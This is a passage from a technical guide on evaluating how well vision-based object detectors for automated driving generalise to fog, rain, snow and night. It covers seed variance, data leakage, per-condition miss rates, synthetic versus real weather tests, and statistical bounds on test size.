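| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |

Copies of the network trained with different random seeds performed nearly the same on ordinary images but clearly differently on altered ones. Their scores on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do best on the altered ones. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Many different networks fit the training data and score equally well on the ordinary test, and the seed determines which of them training produces.

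At altered contrast, pretraining on a huge collection of photographs raised accuracy from 9% to 46%, but the variation between copies was more than twice as large for BiT as for ResNet-50. Pretraining also makes it harder to tell which conditions are "unseen" by the network, because hundreds of millions of photographs almost certainly include night scenes. An assessor should ask which data produced the starting weights.

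Recent work also suggests that variation between seeds matters when evaluating a model. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes this variation in the statistics used in medical imaging, and finds that more evidence is then needed to call one model better than another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines a stricter property, whether a proof exists that no small change to an image can alter the network's answer. Across 10 seeds, the score for this property had a standard deviation of 28.8%, compared with 0.1% for ordinary accuracy in an earlier study of 50 seeds.

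A test result in fog applies only to the set of weights that was tested. If a developer argues that their training process produces networks that work in fog, the assessor needs fog results from networks trained with several different random seeds.

### Fog at night

A detector trained on foggy days and clear nights can still miss a pedestrian on a foggy night, even if the effects of fog and darkness simply add. Many networks compute an unbounded score $z$ for each box and convert it to a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose a pedestrian gets a $z$ of 4 on a clear day, and fog and darkness each lower it by 2.5. In fog by day, or on a clear night, $z$ is 1.5 and the confidence is 0.82. In fog at night, $z$ is −1 and the confidence is 0.27, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses the pedestrian.

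Real conditions may not combine in such an orderly way. Neither training set contains images of fog lit by headlights, so training doesn't determine how the features respond to it.

The cross-tests in *ACDC* indicate how well a network trained in one condition performs in another. The network DeepLabv3+ scored 68.7 in fog when trained on fog, and 58.5 when trained only on night images. At night it scored 59.2 when trained on night images, but only 40.7 when trained on fog. Training on night images prepared the network better for fog than training on fog prepared it for night. The dataset has no subset for fog at night, so its results can't cover that part of an operating domain, however good they are in neighbouring conditions.

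### Three causes of a miss

In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) looked inside two detectors, the two-stage Faster R-CNN and the one-stage RetinaNet, to find why they missed objects. For each missed object, they checked whether any candidate box was in the right place, whether refinement had moved a good box away, whether the network had chosen the wrong class or too low a score, and whether non-maximum suppression had deleted the correct box.

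On ExDark, a set of low-light photographs, Faster R-CNN missed 28% of objects and RetinaNet missed 30%. In 54% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 67% of RetinaNet's, a box was in the right place but no class scored above 0.3. Badly placed boxes accounted for fewer than one in ten of Faster R-CNN's misses and none of RetinaNet's. The photographs came from websites, so they presumably show subjects that someone thought worth publishing, whereas a windscreen camera at night records whatever is in front of it.

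Lowering the threshold may not fix most of these misses, because the largest group includes both objects that scored 0.29 and objects that scored 0.001, which call for different remedies. Leaving aside wrong classes and deleted boxes, the developer has to separate three causes.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The detector found the object but scored it under the threshold | Lower the threshold | A correct box appears while false alarms stay acceptable |
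| The learned features no longer respond | Train on the missing condition | The retrained network finds such objects in fresh images of that condition |
| The image no longer holds the information | Show the image to a person and check another sensor | The other sensor registers the object, but the person can't find it in the image |

Moving the threshold takes the least effort of the tests, so it should come first. The number of false alarms matters as much as the number of recovered boxes. If false alarms multiply, as they did at night for Taylor and colleagues, the threshold isn't the real problem and the developer should go on to the second test.

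*ACDC* gives figures for the retraining test. DeepLabv3+ scored 25.0 at night after training on Cityscapes, a set of street images taken in normal conditions, and 59.2 after training on ACDC's night images. The night images therefore held information that the first network couldn't use. However, the same design scored 46.0 at night after training only on ACDC's rain images. So 21 of the 34 points gained didn't require any night images for training, and probably came largely from getting used to Swiss roads and ACDC's camera. To find out what the missing condition contributes, a developer should also retrain on the same number of familiar-weather images from the new place and camera, and compare the scores.

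Making an image look better to people does not replace this test. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which visually restoring bad-weather images didn't necessarily give the best detection.

In the third test, the person has to look at the recorded image rather than the street, because the eye and the camera differ in the dark. They may brighten the image but shouldn't see the preceding frames, which would show them where to look. A lidar or thermal camera can confirm that somebody was there, but not whether the recorded image contained enough information to find them, so the test needs both comparisons.

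ACDC's annotators marked the regions they couldn't read with certainty, and the researchers used these marks in a score that gives credit for declaring a region unreadable. Giving DeepLabv3+ the marks raised its score by 7.9 points at night, 4.4 in fog and 1.5 in both rain and snow. Lost information seems to matter most at night.

The miss rate can also omit failures from this cause. An annotator who works only from the image can't draw a box around a pedestrian who is invisible in it, and an object without a box can't count as missed. ACDC's annotators also had a picture of each place in normal conditions, but that picture shows the road and the buildings, not the person who was crossing when the night image was taken.

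### Five detectors trained on clear days

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, tested how well detectors trained on clear-day images work in other conditions. They trained five detectors to find cars, buses, trucks and people, using 12,424 clear-day images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset. They then tested the detectors, without any adjustment, on 3,563 other clear-day images from BDD100K and on ACDC images of fog (490), rain (1,661), snow (496) and night (487).

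Their main measure is mAP50, or mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5. The table gives each detector's mAP50 on clear days, on a 100-point scale, and then the percentage of that score it lost in the other conditions.

| Detector | Clear mAP50 | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (small, one-stage) | 60.2 | 0 | 29 | 24 | 58 |
| YOLOv8m (medium, one-stage) | 67.0 | 0 | 25 | 23 | 53 |
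| YOLO11m (medium, one-stage) | 68.2 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 54 |
| Faster R-CNN (two-stage) | 55.9 | 0 | 19 | 16 | 50 |
| DETR (transformer) | 28.0 | 3 | 35 | 24 | 63 |

Night was the worst condition for every detector. Four of the five lost 50 to 58% of their clear-day score, and DETR lost 62.9%. DETR scored only 28.0 on clear days, half the score of the next-weakest detector. It had probably not learned the task properly under the shared training settings, so its result is weak evidence about transformer detectors in general. Each detector was trained with a single random seed, and D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the seed can change how well a model performs in new conditions. The one-point difference between YOLOv8m and YOLO11m at night is therefore not good evidence that either is better.

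YOLO11m missed 45% of the labelled people on clear days and 64% at night, but its confidence scores did not reflect these misses. Mahin and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between the confidence of the returned boxes and the share of them that were correct. YOLO11m's calibration error improved slightly, from 0.021 on clear days to 0.014 at night. This measure is calculated from returned boxes, so it does not account for people the detector missed.

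The losses at night were 22 to 34% for cars, 35 to 49% for people, 77 to 88% for buses and 73 to 91% for trucks. Mahin and colleagues attribute such differences between classes to the size, structure and contrast of the objects. The night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, and the fog images 23 buses, which is too few to support much explanation for the larger vehicles. Each of the three YOLO detectors found 5 of the 22 trucks, and Faster R-CNN found 9.

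The four classes count equally, so those 22 trucks influence the night result as much as 2,000 cars do. Counting only cars and people reduces YOLO11m's loss at night from the published 54% to 27%, which is still serious.

The design used by Mahin and colleagues doesn't isolate the degradation caused by the change in environmental conditions, although they say it does, because the place and the camera change along with the weather. The amount of traffic also changes, from about 11 cars per image in the clear-day test set to between 4 and 5 in the ACDC images. ACDC has only about 1,000 rain images, so more than 600 of the 1,661 images in the rain set must be something else, perhaps the matching pictures taken in normal conditions. If so, the loss reported for rain was partly measured on images taken in good weather.

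The problem is clearest in fog, where Faster R-CNN scored 60.0, 7% better than on clear days. The formula for the loss hides this because it replaces any improvement with zero. Since fog doesn't make cars easier to see, the foggy scenes must have been easier in some other way, or the annotators may have left out distant objects that they couldn't see either.

*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) supports this suspicion. It reports results for EVA-02, a large pretrained detector, after training on all of ACDC's conditions. The detector's average precision was 53.0 in fog, 47.0 in snow, 36.1 in rain, 32.3 in clear weather and 25.6 at night. Unfamiliar weather therefore can't explain why it did so much worse on clear images than on foggy ones. Performance was again worst at night, which suggests that part of the loss at night would remain after retraining.

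Mahin and colleagues could have separated the causes by also testing their detectors on ACDC's normal-condition images, 1,503 of which have labels. The change from clear BDD100K to clear ACDC images would have roughly measured the effect of the new place and camera, and any further change would roughly reflect the effect of the weather. Another option is to stay within one dataset, as *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) did when it trained Faster R-CNN on clear or daytime images from BDD100K and tested it on BDD100K's rain, snow and night images. That comparison still isn't perfectly controlled, because the snow images can only come from places where it snows.

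## Testing generalisation with real, altered and simulated images

A test of generalisation needs images that differ from the training images in known ways. If they hardly differ, the test overstates how well the network generalises. If place, camera and weather all change at once, as in the clear-to-adverse comparison by Mahin and colleagues, nobody can tell which change caused the drop in performance.

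### Splitting by place, day and weather event

A car driving at 50 km/h and recording 10 frames per second moves 1.4 m between frames. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of the frames to training and 20% to testing, the chance that at least one of a test frame's two neighbours is in the training set is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. The test frame and its neighbour show nearly the same scene, for example the same pedestrian in front of the same hedge, so the network can pass the test by memorising the scene.

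*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) reports that leaking 10 to 20% of the images into a clean split strongly raised a network's measured performance. It also found almost identical images in the training and test parts of KITTI, a widely used set of German street images. That split contained no exact duplicates, so searching for duplicate files isn't enough to detect leakage.

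Keeping each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set removes these near-copies, but both sets can still show the same street if the car drove down it again the next morning. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a study of networks that map the road while a car is driving, using two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. In both datasets, some places appear in both the training and test recordings, and scores dropped significantly when the researchers separated the places.

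Recordings from one day also share the path of the sun and the dirt on the lens, and two thousand frames from one foggy morning cover only one instance of fog. Weather conditions can last longer than a day. For example, snow that falls on Monday may still be on the ground on Friday.

A strict split leaves out a lot of data. Suppose a car drives 10 routes on each of 10 days, and the developer reserves two routes and two days for testing. Only the 4 drives on both a reserved route and a reserved day can go into the test set. The 64 drives that involve neither go into the training set, and the developer has to leave out the other 32. Planning separate test routes before recording starts wastes much less data.

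### Leaving out one condition at a time

Even when data is split carefully, every listed condition usually appears in both the training and test sets. To estimate how well a detector will perform in an unlisted condition, such as wildfire smoke, a developer can remove one listed condition from training, test on it, and repeat this for each condition in turn.

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* tested generalisation with real images from BDD100K. A Faster R-CNN trained only on clear-weather images had an average precision of 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. Another, trained only on daytime images, scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. Many of the images labelled "rainy" show only a wet road, so the small drop in rain is weak evidence that the detector can handle rainfall. The developer has to check what a weather label covers before drawing conclusions from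 it.

The training data must also exclude anything that resembles the left-out condition. If that condition is fog, but the training software adds artificial fog to clear images or the training set includes hazy mornings, the network has already been trained on something like fog. The result also applies to the training procedure rather than the final network, which the developer will normally retrain on all conditions.

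### Reporting every cell

The developer should report the miss rate and false alarms per image for each condition cell, at the threshold the detector will use in service. This invented example, with an acceptable miss rate of 10%, shows why one overall figure is not enough.

| Condition cell | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 6,000 | 240 | 4% |
| Rain by day | 2,000 | 120 | 6% |
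| Dry night, street lights | 1,500 | 135 | 9% |
| Dusk, light rain, wet road | 400 | 36 | 9% |
| Rain at night, no street lights | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| All | 10,000 | 576 | 5.8% |

The detector comfortably passes on its overall miss rate, but it misses nearly half of the 100 pedestrians on a dark, wet road. Even if it missed all 100, the overall miss rate would be only 6.3%.

Taylor and colleagues found a milder case in real images. They set a single confidence threshold for fog, rain, snow and sand together, with a limit of 20% missed objects. The detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. With a separate threshold for each condition, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4% in each.

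The report should give the worst cell its own line. With hundreds of cells, some will look bad by chance, so each rate must appear beside the number of objects it is based on.

### Real images of bad weather

Only real images give direct evidence about real conditions, and there are few of them. The table compares the main public sets. The figures for BDD100K come from *Robust Onion* (2026), those for DAWN from Taylor and colleagues, and those for Seeing Through Fog from *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025). The newest set in the table comes from *S2R-Bench* (2025), for which Wang, Yang and colleagues recorded real bad weather to compare it with artificial versions.

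| Set | Labelled images | Origin | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 69,863 for training, 10,000 for validation | United States | "Rainy" often means a wet road |
| ACDC | 4,006 | Switzerland | About 1,000 per condition; no subset for fog at night |
| DAWN | 1,027 | Web photographs of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand | No official split |
| Seeing Through Fog | About 12,000, plus 1,500 from a fog chamber | Over 10,000 km in northern Europe | Its real fog covers visibilities of 20 to 100 m |
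| S2R-Bench | 10,117 | Beijing, December 2023 to January 2024 | One winter; snow, fog and strong light, but no rain category |

The number of images overstates a set's variety when many frames come from the same recording. Of the 10,117 frames in S2R-Bench, 1,604 show fog. The set was drawn from 151 recordings of about 20 seconds each, an average of 67 frames per recording, so the foggy frames represent about 24 recordings, perhaps from only a few days. BDD100K has less of this problem because its annotators labelled only one frame from each video.

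ACDC pairs its bad-weather images with views of the same places in normal conditions. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, point to CATS-V2V, a newer dataset with ten drives at each of ten places in varying weather and light. The repeated drives keep the place constant, though the traffic still changes between visits.

Labelling is harder in these images because the annotators can hardly see the objects either, and any object they overlook is left out of the miss rate. Wang and colleagues drew boxes around objects up to 100 m away in lidar data, then projected the boxes onto the camera images. A car that is not visible in the image can therefore still count as a miss. However, falling snowflakes reflect the laser and fill the lidar measurements with noise. An assessor comparing two miss rates in fog should ask how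 the annotators found the objects, because a more thorough method makes a detector look worse.

### Digitally altered images

Adding artificial fog to a clear image produces a second version of the same scene with the same bounding boxes, so any change in the network's miss rate comes from the added fog.

The common test sets derive from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 for image classifiers. It applies 15 alterations, such as noise, blur, snow, frost and fog, at five severity levels. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* applied them to object detectors the same year. Averaged over all alterations and levels, Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its score on the everyday photographs of PASCAL VOC, 50% on COCO, and only 33% on the street images of Cityscapes, which contain many small objects.

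The 15 alterations do not include rain or night. The size of an alteration, measured in pixel values, was a poor predictor of the harm it does. Impulse noise changes only a few pixels but is far more damaging than fog, which changes nearly every pixel while leaving local structure in place.

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss et al., 2026) provides a current set of 59 alterations, including camera faults and data transmission errors. Its measurements show that the effect of severity level 3 can be barely measurable for one alteration and severe for another. The levels can also be out of order within one alteration. For example, level 3 of "saturate" changes an image less than level 2. A detector that withstands fog up to level 3 has therefore not been shown to work in an operating domain stated in metres of visibility.

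Li and colleagues come closer to what a developer needs. They altered all 7,481 labelled KITTI images with fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, alone and in combination, giving 4,201 weather settings. Their simulated fog weakens light exponentially with distance at a stated rate, so its density can be expressed in physical units. The thickest fog has a rate of 0.06 per metre, which corresponds to an optical range of about 50 m.

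They required each of three detectors to reach an F1 score of 0.65, where

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

and $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct boxes, false alarms and misses. YOLO11s met the requirement in 3,007 of the settings, Faster R-CNN in 2,266 and RT-DETR-L, a fast transformer detector, in 489. The ranking didn't hold everywhere. In one combination of medium fog and the lowest light, YOLO11s was the only one of the three to fail, although it had the best score on unaltered images. A developer who replaces the detector therefore can't reuse the old weather limits.

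The requirement is far too weak for a safety claim, because a detector that misses 40 of 100 vehicles and raises 24 false alarms would meet it, with an F1 score of 0.652.

Testing every combination takes a lot of computing, so Li and colleagues also tried using a statistical model to predict the score at untested settings and choose the most informative one to test next. For combinations of three weather effects, this method needed about 69 of the 729 possible tests on average and met their accuracy targets in 188 of 190 runs. The other two runs each missed one failing setting, out of 6 in one run and 13 in the other. The method finds the edge of the acceptable region quickly but can miss small regions of failure.

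Generative networks, which repaint an image in a new style, can also move or erase objects. *The Domain Is a Residue* (2026) ran a detector on computer-rendered street scenes before and after such networks had made them look more realistic. One network preserved only a sixth of the objects that the detector had originally found, and two others preserved between two thirds and three quarters. If the test set keeps the original bounding boxes, cars that the network erased are wrongly counted as detector misses.

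### Simulators

A simulator builds the whole scene, so the developer can place a child behind a parked van on a foggy night and repeat the test a thousand times. Xia and colleagues point out that nobody can schedule real rain or reproduce it with the same intensity and traffic. Waiting for a dangerous combination of conditions on a public road also exposes people to the failure the test is meant to find. A simulator also provides the position of every object, including those that fog hides completely.

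*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) shows both what the method can do and where it is limited. The researchers, from the US standards institute NIST, simulated a car driving towards a stop sign at 30 mph, using the open simulator CARLA. They ran the camera images through five detectors trained on COCO: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR.

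The first set of tests varied cloud, rain, fog, and the direction and height of the sun, at three levels each. With four degrees of obstruction of the sign, that made 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 went to more extreme weather and added obstacles such as trees and graffiti. To pass, the average confidence of the five detectors had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance:

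$$\text{stopping distance} = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250\,f}$$

Here $s$ is the speed in km/h, $r$ is the reaction time in seconds and $f$ is the road friction. This is a better criterion than the miss rate alone, because detecting a sign at 10 m is too late for a car that needs 25 m to stop.

Fog and a low sun reduced confidence the most. One scenario combined full cloud, the heaviest rain, 57% fog density, a sun 10 degrees above the horizon and a tree partly covering the sign. Average confidence was 0.70 at the stopping distance, rose above 0.75 at about 20 m, fell again, and stayed above 0.75 only from about 8 m onwards. With thicker fog and an altered sign, it was 0.02 at the stopping distance.

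Several features of the study limit the conclusions it can support. All scenarios used the dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 m, even those in heavy rain. The researchers' formula gives about 51 m for wet asphalt, so some wet scenarios that passed may really be failures. Obstruction also accounts for much of the delay in the case studies. With an ambulance partly hiding the sign, the detectors reached the required confidence at about 13.5 m in clear weather, and at 11 to 12 m with cloud, rain, fog and darkness added. In one case study, the researchers attribute intense glare to a sun 10 degrees below the horizon, where it can't shine into a lens.

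Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA's images aren't photorealistic, that its weather is simplified, and that its cameras produce clear pictures at speeds where a real camera's would blur. They checked the simulation against only two real drives, at 10 and 25 mph, with a person standing in front of the sign. In both, confidence collapsed or came too late, much as it had in the simulator. These drives support the findings about obstruction but can't confirm those about fog or low sun.

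### Whether artificial tests predict real results

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested the same networks on altered Cityscapes images and on real ACDC images. The networks label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, so the results apply to detectors only by analogy. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if the paired scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

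| Altered images | Real images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 alterations, averaged | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that altered images are a reliable substitute. That may be fair for choosing between networks, but it doesn't follow for a safety claim, which depends on individual conditions. Results on artificial fog explain only about 12% of the variation in results in real fog (0.35 squared). Artificial frost predicted results in real fog better than artificial fog did, so resembling the right weather isn't what makes an alteration predictive. The weak result for night is unsurprising because the "brightness" alteration makes images brighter.

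A correlation also doesn't measure how well the networks perform. If every network missed exactly three times as many objects in real fog as in artificial fog, the correlation would still be 1.

Wang and colleagues trained SMOKE, a network that estimates cars' 3D positions from a single camera image, on clear recordings from Beijing. They then compared its average precision for cars on images of real bad weather and on clear images altered with three software packages.

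| Condition | Real images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8, 23.1 and 31.4 |
| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4, 16.4 and 22.4 |
| Strong light | 22.4 | 15.5, 16.5 and 31.5 |
| Fog | 7.9 | 22.7, 29.9 and 30.6 |

In light snow, scores on altered images from all three packages were within about 25% of the score on real images. In fog, they were about three to four times as high. The real and altered images show different scenes, which probably accounts for some of the gap, and SMOKE's scores are low throughout. Still, among the conditions with a direct counterpart, both studies found artificial images least trustworthy in fog, and here the error is dangerous because it overstates how well the network performs.

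*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false confidence" for when an artificial test is milder than reality and misses real failures. In the opposite error, engineers chase faults that exist only in the simulator. The paper surveys 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Nearly all report some measurement or validation, but only 61 combine different kinds of measure, such as the realism of the images and the behaviour of the car. Even combining measures doesn't establish whether a particular difference between simulation and reality would change a test's result.

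### What artificial tests have to show first

Matching artificial weather to the appearance of real weather is a first step. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its artificial rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range found in real photographs. It states that this doesn't show whether the results carry over to real weather. To establish that, the developer has to compare the detector's errors on artificial and real images.

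The comparison between real and simulated images should use the deployed detector at its deployed threshold, in the same condition cell and at the same object distances, and it should include clear weather. If the detector misses 5% of pedestrians in real clear images and 15% in simulated clear images, the rendering is causing errors, and the simulated fog result includes both those errors and the effect of fog.

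Simulated and real results need to be compared at more than one severity. Suppose that in thin fog the detector misses 12% of pedestrians in real images and 11% in simulated ones, but in thicker fog it misses 30% and 16%. Trusting the simulator because it matched in thin fog would then mean passing a detector that is unsafe in thicker fog. The error at physical test sites can also vary with the setting. The CARISSMA rain field falls far short of its nominal rate at a setting of 50 mm/h but, according to Xia and colleagues, delivers 87% of it at 10 mm/h, so a correction measured at one setting would be wrong at another.

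A fog chamber lets a developer compare simulated fog with real fog on the same scene. The developer photographs the scene in clear air, fills the chamber with fog to a measured visibility, and photographs it again. They then add simulated fog of the same visibility to the clear picture and compare which objects the detector misses in each foggy version. The chamber can't reproduce daylight scattered through a kilometre of fog, so the developer still needs some outdoor images.

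The developer should decide in advance how much results on artificial images may differ from results on real ones, and accept larger differences only where the artificial test is harder than the real one. The artificial tests can then count as evidence for settings between those the developer checked against real images. They don't count for thicker fog than the developer checked, or for fog at night if the developer checked fog and night only separately.

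Until an artificial test has passed such a comparison, a network's failures on it are more useful than its passes. If the network fails in simulated low sun and fog, the developer knows which real images to collect, but the cell still counts as untested if the network passes.

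## How much test data supports a claim

Suppose a detector misses nothing in a set of real images from one condition cell. How strong a claim this supports depends on how many independent chances the detector had to fail, which is usually far fewer than the number of images.

There are two ways to calculate what claim a result supports: from the training images and the network's complexity, or from a separate test set. For detectors, only the test set currently gives useful numbers.

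### The generalisation gap

EASA's *Concept Paper* defines the generalisation gap $G$ as the difference between a network's error in operation and its error on the training data. Nobody can measure the error in operation beforehand, so a generalisation bound is a statement about probability:

$$P(G < \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance and $\delta$ is the probability that the statement fails because the developer drew misleading data by chance. If both are 0.05 and the network gets 3% of the training images wrong, its error in use should be below 8%, and fewer than one training set in twenty would make that conclusion false.

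The developer shouldn't pick the tolerance for convenience. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives it from the error rates that the safety analysis requires, and then calculates the minimum number of independent samples.

### Bounds from the training data

EASA plans to ask applicants for generalisation bounds, and prints the classic one, by Vapnik and Chervonenkis:

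$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d_{VC}\,\log\frac{2N}{d_{VC}} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{N}}$$

$N$ is the number of training images. The VC dimension, $d_{VC}$, measures how flexible a family of networks is. It is the size of the largest set of images that the family can label in every possible yes-or-no way by changing only the weights.

A VC dimension of one million is modest for a network with millions of weights. With that dimension, a gap of 0.05 requires the fraction under the root to be 0.0025, which takes about 3.5 billion images. With 10 million images, the bound is 0.55, which is too large to be useful. Higher confidence requires very little extra data, because reducing $\delta$ from 0.05 to one in a billion adds only 18 to a numerator of about 8.9 million.

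Compression bounds count the networks that training could have produced. If there are only $|\mathcal{H}|$ of them, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{H}| + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the error on $n$ images and $R$ the error on new images of the same kind. A network that fits into a file of $l$ bits is one of at most $2^l$ networks, so a smaller file gives a tighter bound. The compression has to be extreme, though. With 50,000 images and a gap of 0.05, the file can be about 45 bytes long.

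PAC-Bayes bounds use a random network, whose weights are drawn from a distribution around the trained values. They replace $\log|\mathcal{H}|$ with a measure of how far training moved this distribution from a starting distribution. The resulting bound applies to the random network, so the developer still has to relate it to the network they deploy.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) combined the two ideas in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They could guarantee an error of at most 93.5% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Letting the starting distribution depend on part of the training data reduced this to 40.9%. But testing the starting network on the remaining images gave bounds at least as good as those earlier researchers had obtained with data-dependent PAC-Bayes methods.

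More recent work has produced much better numbers. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) bounds the error of a simpler stand-in network and adds a limit on how often the stand-in disagrees with the real one. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains five extra copies of the network, each without a fifth of the images. It checks how well each copy's features predict the classes of the missing fifth, then adds terms for disagreement between the classifiers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the table are collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

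| Images | Classifier | Measured error | Guaranteed maximum | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 5.8% | 35.1% | Compression (Bazinet and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 5.8% | 28.1% | PAC-Bayes (Bazinet and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 5.8% | 17.4% | Stand-in tested on held-out images (Bazinet and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% | Features (Göring and colleagues) |
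| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 44.6% | Features (Göring and colleagues) |
| ImageNet | Nearest neighbours on features from DINOv2, a large pretrained network | 20.9% | 23.1% | Held-out images (Göring and colleagues) |

The tightest results all come from images held out of training. Even the compression result depends on them, because the compressed part of the CIFAR-10 stand-in, about 30 bytes, hardly improved on a network that Bazinet and colleagues had already trained on half the images. An ordinary test set gives a tighter bound. If a network gets 430 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images wrong, that supports a claim that its error is below about 4.7%, compared with the 12.4% in the table.

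*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) also judges the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks to be significantly weaker than estimates from a test set. The situation is worse for detectors, because every network in the table classifies only whole images. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* notes that object detection lacks a theoretical framework for such bounds.

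*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes avoiding the problem by checking a network's answer at every point of a grid of inputs and storing the corrections. This is possible for a system with a few inputs, but not for a camera image made of 2.8 million numbers.

### Bounds from an independent test set

If the developer fixes the network before using the test images, there is only one network to count, so $|\mathcal{H}|$ is 1. Its logarithm is then zero, and the formula no longer depends on the network's size. For a gap of 0.05 between measured error and error in use, with $\delta$ also 0.05, about 600 independent test images are enough, compared with 3.5 billion under the VC bound.

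This simplified formula is Hoeffding's inequality. EASA accepts that bounds for large networks are often too loose and points to test-phase bounds as an alternative, though these require a large test set in addition to the training data.

Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful when failures are rare. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which builds a certification scheme on it, warns that developers may end up retraining or abandoning networks that are in fact safe enough. An exact calculation is easy. Call each chance to fail a trial, and let $p$ be the true failure rate. The probability of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To reject a rate of $p$ with 95% confidence, the developer needs

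$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 1 in 1,000. Using Hoeffding's inequality, the developer would need about 1.5 million.

A sensible trial is one encounter with a pedestrian, which counts as a failure if the detector hasn't found them by the time the car must start braking. This is more practical than counting individual boxes. YOLO11m missed 45% of the labelled people on clear days in the test by Mahin and colleagues, and a detector like that can't get through 3,000 individual boxes without a miss. The developer has to define the trial before the test, because the claim will be about encounters rather than frames.

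A good detector can fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance only rises to 74%.

### When the detector fails during the test

With $k$ failures in $n$ trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is the largest $p$ for which a result this good still has a probability of at least $\delta$:

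$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} \ge \delta$$

Bazinet and colleagues point out that no tighter bound exists for independent trials. The table gives the approximate number of trials needed to support a rate under 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

| Failures | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

The developer must choose a row before the test. Suppose they plan 3,000 trials, see one failure, and extend the test to 4,700. A detector with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 can now pass with either no failures in 3,000 trials or one in 4,700, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Each further extension raises that chance again.

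By the same formula, a small test supports only a weak claim. If a detector misses 8 of 100 independent pedestrians, its measured miss rate is 8%, but the test only supports a claim that the true rate is below 14%. Missing 36 of 400 pedestrians, or 9%, is not enough to show that a detector meets a 10% limit, because a detector with a true miss rate of 10% would do at least this well in more than a quarter of such tests. At a measured 9%, the developer needs about 2,500 pedestrians to show that the true rate is below 10%.

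Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, a white paper from the inspection company TÜV Austria. If the required accuracy is 90%, getting 94% of 100 samples right isn't enough to show that a classifier meets the requirement, but getting 94% of 200 samples right is.

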